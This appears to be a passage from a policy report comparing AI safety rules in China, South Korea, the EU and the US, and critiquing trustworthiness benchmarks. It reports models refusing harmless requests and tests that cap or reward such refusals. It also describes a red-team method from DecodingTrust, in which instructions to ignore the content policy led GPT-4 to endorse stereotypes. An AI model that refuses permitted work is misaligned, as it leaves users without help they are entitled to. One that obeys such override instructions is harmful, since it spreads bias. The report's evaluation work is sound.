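### A standard with pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, specifies how safe a chatbot's answers have to be, which the measures do not. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but providers follow it because it describes what a security assessment should cover.

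The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specialised services such as medical advice. Before collecting data from a source, the provider checks a sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then has to pass these tests:

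| Subject of the test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

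The main question bank must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. For example, if a provider draws 1,000 questions and has its staff mark the answers, the service passes with at most 100 unacceptable answers.

Suppose two developers each find that 880 of their model's 1,000 answers are acceptable. Both would fail the Chinese test. NIST's framework has no pass mark, so a developer that had set its limit at 85% could release its model, while one that had chosen 95% would hold its model back, and both would have followed the framework. California would punish the first developer only if the answers concerned catastrophic risks and the developer's own published framework had promised something stricter.

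The last test in the table limits unnecessary refusals, which most frameworks don't address. A chatbot that refused to discuss politics, history or religion at all would fail it. Meta's Llama 2 would probably have failed too, judging by its XSTest results, although the two tests use different questions.

Fixed numbers also have weaknesses. A chatbot that answers only 89% of questions acceptably still has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% on a test of 1,000 questions drawn from a large bank. An average can also hide a serious fault, since all 100 permitted failures could concern the same risk. And 90% would be a poor standard for questions about drug doses, where getting one answer in ten wrong could kill people.

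A larger weakness is that the provider can write the questions and mark the answers itself, or hire someone to do so. Easy questions would produce a high score that is a poor measure of what the test is meant to assess. The regulator can ask its own questions before it accepts a filing, which makes cheating riskier, but outsiders can't see how strict the regulator is.

The 31 risks also mostly concern the content a service produces. China's main guidance on dangers such as loss of control is a separate, voluntary framework, published in 2024 and updated in 2025.

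### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It also applies to foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users, and it has three main sets of duties:

- Transparency: a company must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and must label its output. Realistic fakes need a label that people will clearly notice.
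- High-impact AI: systems used in areas such as health care, hiring, loans and energy need a risk management plan, human oversight, explanations where technically possible, and records of the safety measures taken.
- Safety of very large models: the operator has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

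The compute threshold for the third set is 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as in California and New York. Meeting it is not enough, because the ministry also considers how advanced and risky the system is. The other two sets do not depend on compute, so a small company's loan-scoring model can have more duties than a much larger model that writes poems.

The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order a company to stop or correct it. A company can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for ignoring such an order, failing to tell users about the AI, or failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea. A company that neglects its safety duties would normally be fined only if it then disobeys an order. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so none were expected before late January 2027. During this period, it would investigate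 only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

A fine of $20,000 will not deter a company with billions in revenue. An order to suspend a service could cost the company far more, so the Act's effectiveness depends mostly on whether the ministry is willing to issue one.

### Countries that rely on guidance and existing law

Japan, the United Kingdom and India rely mainly on guidance and on laws that were not written for AI. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it contains no fines. In a 2023 white paper, the British government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and the ability to contest decisions, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but developers give it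 access voluntarily. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 concluded that existing laws, such as those on data protection and online content, could handle most risks for now.

Countries that take this approach still regulate some uses of AI. A British bank that uses a language model to reject loan applicants must obey equality and data protection law. In February 2026, India made labels compulsory for realistic AI-generated content and shortened the time platforms have to remove illegal material. However, developers may have no duty to test their models for dangerous abilities before release.

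### One model in each place

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is enough to exceed every compute threshold mentioned so far. If the company offered the model as a public chatbot in each place under the rules due to apply in early 2027, it would owe roughly the following:

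| | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a framework, publish a model report, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Much the same, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
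| China | Pass the content tests, file the service with the regulator, label output | Cyberspace Administration of China | Depends on other laws, and the service can be suspended |
| South Korea | Label output, appoint a local representative, and probably assess and report safety risks | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, after the grace period |
| Japan, UK, India | No general duty to test the model before release, but existing laws apply to its uses | Existing regulators | Depends on the law broken |

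If the company used the model only internally, it would still have to give California and New York a framework and regular risk summaries, but China's measures would not apply. If it had instead trained and released a model a tenth as large, the American laws and South Korea's safety duty would not apply, but China's tests would be the same.

The laws differ most over content. If a user asks the chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, an accurate and complete answer would satisfy NIST's first characteristic, validity and reliability, and would break no rule in California or New York. In China the same answer could count as a failure because the government treats the subject as forbidden, even though the Chinese measures also call for accuracy.

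The First Amendment makes similar rules difficult in the United States because it limits the government's power to dictate speech. The Great American AI Act draft also has a section on preventing censorship. The federal government does, however, try to influence content as a customer. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that meet its criteria for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A company can refuse those terms and still sell its chatbot to everyone else, which it could not do in China if it refused to file. South Korea's Act mostly regulates disclosure. It requires a clear label on a political deepfake, though other laws may prohibit the deepfake altogether.

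China's standard comes closest to the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness, which calls for meeting stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. But many of the expectations in the standard are the government's, and these can conflict with those of other stakeholders, such as users who want an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. California leaves such expectations to the market and focuses on disasters that almost everyone wants to prevent, but it lets each developer decide how to measure the danger.

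## Who writes the requirements, and who is heard?

Elected legislators passed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, but much of the detail that developers follow comes from appointed experts, officials, engineers and company staff. They have used four main procedures:

| | Who writes the text | Who can comment | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Members chosen by the European Commission | Anyone, on a draft | The group |
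| NIST | Agency staff | Anyone | NIST |
| European standards committee | Experts who join through national standards bodies | Anyone in a member country | National bodies, then the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs | Nearly 1,000 participants | The chairs, then the Commission |

### An appointed expert group

In 2018 the European Commission chose 52 people from companies, universities and civil society for its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group wrote a draft, invited comments and decided for itself what to change. It finished its guidelines within ten months, which is fast for such a document, but much of their content depended on whom the Commission had chosen.

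*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, a press investigation, cites internal documents showing that the EU originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer company representatives. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) got a seat only after one of its member unions gave one up. At least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. These ties don't prove that anyone changed their opinion, but counting only company employees would miss them. An EU spokesperson replied that the members had broad expertise and diverse views, and explained the small number of ethicists by saying that the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics".

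Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who called the group's guiding idea nonsense, described its discussions in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. Metzinger said that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and that members from industry and others who wanted a more positive document then insisted on dropping the term "red lines" as well. The published guidelines discuss autonomous weapons and citizen scoring under the heading of "critical concerns".

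Metzinger was a disappointed participant, and other members may remember the discussions differently, but the softer wording is visible in the final text. Legislators later restored one of the red lines when they banned social scoring in the AI Act. The Act doesn't cover military uses, including autonomous weapons.

### Open drafting at NIST

NIST's staff draft its documents, publish the drafts for comment and revise them after reading the comments. They received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations on drafts of the AI Risk Management Framework. Anyone can comment, but there is no vote, and NIST decides which comments to accept.

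NIST is now trying to extend this openness to technical standards. Standards bodies can take years to reach agreement, and many of the people who use AI or are affected by it never attend their meetings. In a pilot project, NIST writes a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that is as thorough as possible, before a standards body begins its own work. NIST describes the procedure roughly like this:

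1. It proposes topics and asks which ones matter most and what they should cover.
2. It publishes a concept paper on each topic it selects.
3. It collects comments and writes a first draft.
4. It revises the draft after further comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body, which will probably change it.

The first full draft came out in July 2026 and covers the documents that developers publish about their models and datasets. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) explains that the draft contains templates for describing models and datasets consistently, along with advice on common trade-offs. The templates list what developers should include and what they could include. If two developers filled in the same template, a hospital choosing a model for its chatbot could compare their entries line by line. Small organisations that can't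 afford to design their own templates could also use these.

NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September and makes every submission public. This lets outsiders see who asked for what, which is often impossible with a standards committee. A second zero draft, on testing, will offer a general framework without recommending particular methods.

A large company can pay specialists to study each draft, while a patients' group may have to rely on volunteers. A company that loses an argument at NIST can also try again when the draft reaches the standards body.

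### When the government changes

In its July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, an instruction that didn't come from a comment round. The instruction named only the main framework, but three of the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) concern closely related subjects.

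An elected government is entitled to direct its own agency, and voters can remove that government, which they can't do to a standards committee. But other countries and companies also use NIST's framework, partly because they regard it as technical advice. They have less reason to use it if its list of risks depends on who won the last election. NIST hasn't finished the revision, so we don't yet know how much will change. NIST could, for example, keep a test of whether a chatbot gives minority patients more wrong answers and just describe the test in different words.

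The government has also renamed NIST's AI institute twice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

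The center's mission has changed along with its name. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center will evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as those from cybersecurity and chemical weapons. It will also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The center may find it harder to criticise an industry that it also promotes abroad.

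Much of the testing has continued, though. NIST's list of the institute's work includes joint tests with its British counterpart under both earlier names, and evaluations of Chinese models in 2025 and 2026. CAISSI is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much more people can do with a model's help.

### Consensus in a standards committee

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. Its harmonised standards for the AI Act go through six stages, which the European Commission and the standards bodies describe along these lines:

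1. Request: the Commission lists the subjects it wants standards to cover. For AI there are ten, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
2. Drafting: experts write and discuss the text in working groups. Anyone who wants to join has to apply through a national standards body.
3. Public enquiry: people and organisations in any member country can comment on the draft. ETUC (2025) points out in a newsletter that they don't have to belong to their national standards body.
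4. Vote: the national bodies approve or reject the standard.
5. Review: the Commission compares the standard with the law and with a checklist, which asks, for example, whether other people could reproduce the tests.
6. Citation: if the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

After the last stage, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply, and a public authority has to prove otherwise. The European Parliament or a national government can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

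Seven Commission officials have registered as observers on JTC 21. They can explain what the Act means and warn that a draft won't pass the review, but they don't write the text or vote on it. The standards now in development cover high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring software, so providers of general-purpose models still have only the Code to follow.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and wanted them by the end of April 2025. It had to amend the request in 2025 to match the final Act.

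The drafts also had serious problems. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said the main faults were in the standards' level of technical detail, structure, scope, and how they fitted together.

The committee also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The Commission decided that this standard had a different purpose from the Act's rules on quality management and a different idea of risk. ISO's management standards mainly address uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people. A bank could be good at managing the risk of losing money on bad loans and still treat applicants unfairly.

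Consensus is also slow, because a committee has to discuss objections before moving on. In late 2025 JTC 21 adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

CEN and CENELEC went further that October. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would complete the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the full working groups for final comments. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could also skip the formal vote, but any comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version.

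If a consumer group noticed during the enquiry that a bias test missed recent immigrants, the committee could agree and still publish the standard unchanged. CEN and CENELEC replied to such concerns by stressing that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measures are temporary. Their reply is reasonable if the second version follows quickly, but by then many companies will already have built their procedures around the first.

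One of the standards, EN 18286, has now gone through the whole process. It covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to ensure its systems comply with the Act, including checks after they go on sale. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company that sells credit-scoring software can follow EN 18286 to show that its procedures are adequate, but not that its scores are accurate.

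### How the delay changed the law

The EU's 2026 amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for safety components by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. According to Mayer Brown, the delay was meant to give standards and other support time to be ready.

Companies fairly complained that, under the old dates, a small software firm would have faced fines for breaking rules whose technical meaning nobody had settled. But the postponement leaves people without these protections for longer, and some of the effects could last well beyond 2027. The rules apply to a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without the system falling under the rules, as long as nobody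 significantly changes its design.

The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate, so the committee's lateness didn't make this outcome inevitable. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Writing them would have required technical staff and probably a long argument with industry, but they would have given companies something to follow.

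### A code with independent chairs

The AI Office organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it and chaired four working groups. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, developers, safety experts, national officials and civil society organisations.

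The work began in September 2024, and the chairs read participants' comments on each draft before writing the next. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* recounts that they produced three drafts before the final version, which came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The participants didn't vote, so neither companies nor anyone else could block a measure by refusing to agree. But the chairs had to write a code that companies would be willing to sign.

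The early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess. In an especially controversial change, the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. The final Code requires developers to assess four specific risks, and discrimination is not one of them. A developer still has to look for other risks, but it could conclude that discrimination by its model was not a systemic risk and stop assessing it.

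A legal argument for the change is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, while much smaller models can also discriminate. Critics instead saw the influence of industry. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. The US mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to object to the Code.

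As the drafting neared its end in June 2025, the two groups took their concerns about conflicts of interest to the Ombudsman, saying that the Commission had failed to respond, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Later that month, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

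Part of this access was official. The Commission planned separate workshops between the chairs and model providers during the drafting, reasoning that the Code was mainly for providers, and promised minutes to the other participants. It makes sense to ask developers whether a test is technically possible, but less sense to ask only them how much risk the public should accept, and discussion in a private workshop can easily move from the first question to the second.

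Industry didn't get everything it wanted. The technology trade association CCIA Europe (2025) complained on the day of publication that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", and Meta refused to sign. These objections are weak evidence that the Code is independent of industry, since trade associations rarely call new rules too lenient, but they make it hard to argue that companies simply wrote the Code themselves.

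Discussion of what the Code means has since moved to a smaller group, a taskforce where the signatories meet the AI Office. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such a clause might let a developer go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released an unsafe one. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. How the Office interprets "exceptional" could matter as much as anything in the three drafts, but most people who commented on those drafts are not on the taskforce.

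### Counting the members of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory has also investigated the standards committee. Its report, *Bias baked in* (2025), argues that companies are writing the rules for their own products in private. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that 55% of the 143 committee members the group identified came from companies or consultancies.

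The Commission, by contrast, says that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Its figure comes from a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent the experts in March 2025, asking whom they represented.

The two counts are closer than they seem. If 55% of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies, that is 79 people, which leaves 64 others. If eight of the 79 were consultants who called themselves "independent" in the questionnaire and were counted with the others, the others would have a majority of 72 to 71. This explanation is hard to check because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics.

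Both figures are also only rough measures of influence. An expert whose employer pays for three days of committee work a week can write far more of a standard than a volunteer who attends one meeting a month. The EU tries to reduce this imbalance with grants, which average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 a year for ETUC. These grants cover work on all standards, not only those for AI.

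Some groups outside large industry also have important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management. ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly just follows the discussions. So the evidence supports saying that companies have a large presence on JTC 21, but not that they control everything it writes.

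### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission had not made the committee's work open or balanced enough. It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, and the meeting minutes made public.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She added that the EU's Court of Justice considers harmonised standards part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

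The Commission made three main points in its February 2026 reply:

- A draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, so the Court's ruling on public access to standards doesn't cover drafts or minutes.
- Publishing the committee's working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.
- The conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude companies that make AI, and the committee needs their knowledge.

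The first point is a plausible reading of the law, but it means that the public can see the arguments for a rule only if someone chooses to publish them. The third is less convincing, because the High-Level Expert Group of 2018 was a Commission expert group and had many members from industry. A committee can also publish the names of its members' employers without excluding anybody.

The Commission also admitted that it doesn't know whom the experts work for. The committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each of them.

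Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, would review the standards properly before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. But Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The decision doesn't settle whether a private committee should decide how to protect people's rights.

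### Who should settle questions of value?

The Commission's best argument for leaving standards to technical committees is that engineers can't work from legal principles alone. Someone has to turn "appropriate accuracy" into a test that a laboratory can repeat, and many of the people who know how to do that are employed by companies that build AI. Those companies will also be the main users of the standards. A committee without these companies might write a test that is impossible to run or easy to cheat.

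The opposing argument is that a technical choice can decide a question of value without anyone noticing. Suppose a standard allows a difference of at most two percentage points between the error rates for two groups of loan applicants, and a bank receives 1,000 applications from each group:

- Group A has 800 reliable applicants, and the bank wrongly rejects 40 of them.
- Group B has 500 reliable applicants, and the bank wrongly rejects 50 of them.

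The bank passes if the standard counts wrongful rejections as a share of all applicants (4% and 5%), but fails if it counts them as a share of reliable applicants (5% and 10%). A statistician can explain the difference between the two measures, but statistical expertise doesn't determine which is fairer. A reliable applicant in group B is twice as likely to be wrongly refused a loan as one in the other group, and so has good reason to care which measure the committee picks.

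Dividing the work would help. Engineers could propose several workable measures and explain who would gain or lose under each, and a public body could then choose the measure and the limit. The Commission or the national regulators would be slower than a committee, and they might listen too much to industry. But they would have to give reasons in public, and elected politicians could overrule them.

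The expertise argument is also weaker than it seems, because companies can supply the knowledge a committee needs without choosing the limits themselves. Academics and other independent experts wrote the Code, with companies as advisers, and a dozen officials found serious faults in JTC 21's drafts.

Making the process more open would be easier than dividing the work differently. The Commission already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how well they represent different interests. It could ask them to list the employers of experts who agree to be named, and then publish the reports.

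## How can anyone check that a model meets a requirement?

A committee that agreed on a limit for discrimination would still need a test to show whether a system stays within it. Designing the test involves several choices, and each can turn a pass into a failure, so two competent testers can reach opposite verdicts under the same legal wording.

### From a word to a verdict

Suppose a bank wants an assistant, built on a general language model, to recommend which loan applications to approve. The requirement is that it not discriminate against women. A tester writes 1,000 invented applications and makes two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The assistant recommends approval for 700 of the men and 680 of the women. The gap of two percentage points is within the tester's limit of three, so the assistant passes.

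| Step | The tester's choice | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Treating two people differently because of their sex | Also counting neutral rules that hurt more women, such as marking down part-time work |
| Metric | The gap between approval rates | The share of applications in which the name changed the outcome |
| Test data | Invented applications | The bank's past applications |
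| Threshold | Three percentage points | One point, or none |
| Result | The best estimate of the gap | The largest gap that the data can't rule out |

The second metric could reverse the result. Suppose the assistant approved only the man in 40 pairs and only the woman in 20. These cases partly cancel out in the approval rates, but the name changed the outcome in 60 pairs, or 6%, so the assistant would fail under the same limit of three.

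The last row matters too, because another 1,000 applications would give a slightly different gap. For paired data like these, a 95% confidence interval is roughly:

0.02 ± 1.96 × √(60 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.02 ± 0.015

The true gap probably lies between 0.5 and 3.5 points. The tester can therefore say that the assistant favours men and that the gap is probably below the limit, but can't rule out a gap above it. If the pattern held, about 2,300 pairs would be enough to show whether the gap is below the limit.

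Statistics can't determine the threshold. A government can set one, as China did with its pass marks for chatbots, but the AI Act sets none for discrimination, so for now the bank or its supplier has to choose.

### DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

Researchers have built large suites of tests that make these choices for general language models. An early one, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and fairness.

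To measure stereotypes, the researchers wrote statements that linked 24 demographic groups to 16 topics, such as drug dealing and leadership. They recorded how often each model agreed under three sets of background instructions. The first was neutral, the second told the model to ignore its content policy, and the third also told it to be biased against the group in question.

Under the first two instructions, neither model was strongly biased on most topics. Under the third, both agreed with many of the stereotypes, and GPT-4 did so more often than the older model. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 followed the misleading instructions more precisely. Neutral instructions alone would not have revealed this weakness, and a tester who used only hostile ones would have overstated the bias that ordinary users encounter.

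*Position: TrustLLM* (2024) covered more models, 16 in all, with more than 30 datasets. It proposed principles for eight aspects of trustworthiness but tested only six. According to the project's website, *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, the team left out transparency and accountability because these are hard to benchmark. The omission is reasonable, but it means that a model can score highly without being tested for transparency or accountability, which are on almost every list of principles.

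The study found that some models refused harmless requests, and that more capable models were generally more trustworthy. But *TrustLDM* (2026) cites a 2024 study of open models in which more capable models were not necessarily more trustworthy, and GPT-4's compliance with hostile instructions also suggests that capability doesn't guarantee trustworthiness.

Fairness tests can also reward refusals. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes three common tasks: recognising stereotypes, predicting salaries for people of different sexes or races, and answering questions about preferences. On the preference questions, a model counts as fair if it stays neutral or declines to answer. That may suit a question about which religion is best, but the bank's assistant has to recommend something, so its ability to decline is little evidence that it is fair.

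### From the AI Act to a score

Neither suite started from a law. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, did, working through the text of the AI Act and matching its requirements to existing benchmarks. For non-discrimination, their route had four steps:

1. They took the Act's principle that AI should avoid "discriminatory impacts and unfair biases".
2. They split it into two technical properties. Bias is the way a model represents groups, for example by associating one with crime. Fairness is whether it treats people differently in a concrete task.
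3. They chose three benchmarks for bias and two for fairness. One of the bias benchmarks checks whether a model falls back on prejudice when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The fairness benchmarks check whether a person's sex affects the model's guess about their income, and whether people with different protected characteristics get different recommendations.
4. They converted each result to a score from 0 to 1 and took simple averages, because the Act doesn't rank its requirements.

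They ran the suite on twelve models. These are four of the results:

| Model | Bias | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Yi-34B Chat | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2-70B Chat | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-72B Chat | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 Turbo and Yi-34B have the same average, but a bank choosing a model for loan decisions would have good reason to prefer Yi-34B for its fairness score. The GPT-4 Turbo figure also leaves out a bias test that the team couldn't run. Both models are old now, but averages can still hide differences like this.

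Guldimann and colleagues could not usefully score models on some of the Act's requirements. All twelve models got full marks for protecting personal data because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them. The researchers found no adequate tool for measuring whether a language model's explanations are sound, and no clear technical definition of how easily people can correct a system's outcomes. They set no test for human oversight because it depends on the whole system rather than on the model alone.

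They also declined to judge legal compliance from the scores, since nobody had set the standards for deciding whether 0.68 is enough. They did conclude, without needing a threshold, that none of the models fully complied, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little about training and data.

### Tests that change

A fixed set of questions becomes outdated as developers release new models. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) calls DecodingTrust and TrustLLM valuable snapshots of a single point in time. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, tried to solve this problem with TrustGen, a platform that generates new tests. One module gathers material, for instance by browsing the web. A second turns the material into test cases, and a third varies their wording and context so that results don't depend on one particular phrasing.

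Huang and colleagues tested text, image and vision-language models. Of eight image generators, DALL-E 3 had the highest safety score (94 out of 100) and the lowest fairness score (66). All 19 language models scored above 82 for safety, but none scored above 69 for truthfulness.

They also report that the leading models' overall scores now differ by less than ten points in most cases. This claim needs some caution for language models, because 16 of the 19 have the same published score for fairness as for privacy, to two decimal places. That is probably a mistake, and the overall averages include those scores.

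*DyMT-ESB* (2026) applies the idea of fresh tests to whole conversations. It starts from 240 stereotypes, 40 each for age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. A language model plays the user for five or ten turns, writing each message as the conversation unfolds, and then judges whether the answers were biased. The experiment tested six other models, so no model judged its own answers, and people checked how reliable the judgments were. These conversations are closer to real use than single questions. But if the model that plays the user lacks information about some form of prejudice, its messages won't cover it and its judgments won't detect it.

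Results from fresh tests are also harder to compare. If a supplier's model scores 80 in March and 84 in September on different questions, the model may have improved or the September questions may have been easier. A tester can distinguish between these explanations by including the same small set of private questions in each test.

### Does the test measure what it is named after?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers read the 445 articles that introduced a suitable benchmark. Nearly all had at least one weakness:

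- Definitions: 78% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Tests of alignment often had this problem, with terms such as "harmlessness".
- Tasks: fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- Samples: more than a quarter relied at least partly on data that happened to be easy to get.
- Reuse: 38% took questions from older benchmarks or human exams.
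- Statistics: only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Justification: 53% offered any evidence that their test measured the right thing.

One of their examples shows how reusing human exam questions to test a model can mislead. Mathematics exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model that does well on such an exam may still fail with larger numbers, so its score is a poor guide to how well it would do arithmetic at a bank.

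The review is limited to published research, and companies' private tests may be better or worse. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, which suggests that judging validity is partly subjective.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a quantitative way to check validity, borrowed from the social sciences. Nobody can observe a quality such as mathematical reasoning directly, but several tests of it should rank models similarly (convergent validity). The results of those tests should also match each other more closely than they match the results of tests for something else (discriminant validity). If a "fairness" score rose and fell exactly with general knowledge, it would probably be measuring general knowledge.

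The COMPL-AI scores allow a rough check of this kind. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the bias and fairness scores is about −0.5, so models with better bias scores tended to have worse fairness scores. Twelve models are too few to prove much, and Guldimann and colleagues intended the two scores to measure different things. But the result is a reason not to treat either score, or their average, as a measure of "non-discrimination".

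### Failures too rare to see

Even a valid test may be too short. The earlier hospital example needed about 3,000 clean conversations to support a limit of one dangerous answer in 1,000. The general rule follows from the same formula. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the largest *p* that is still compatible with *n* clean trials, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

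Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a rate below one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean trials.

A target of one failure per million conversations isn't excessive, since a chatbot that held 50 million conversations a day would still fail 50 times a day. But at two minutes each, a person would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, to check the three million test conversations. Software can check them faster, but if it missed a fifth of the failures, the tester would need 3.75 million conversations if the software found no failures, or about 5.9 million if it found one.

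The trials also have to be independent. A tester could reach three million trials by rewording 3,000 questions in 1,000 ways each. But if the model tends to get a question right in every wording or wrong in every wording, the test provides little more information than 3,000 trials would, and supports a limit closer to one in 1,000. The rule is also of little use for predicting how a model will hold up against an attacker, because an attacker doesn't ask random questions but keeps looking until something works.

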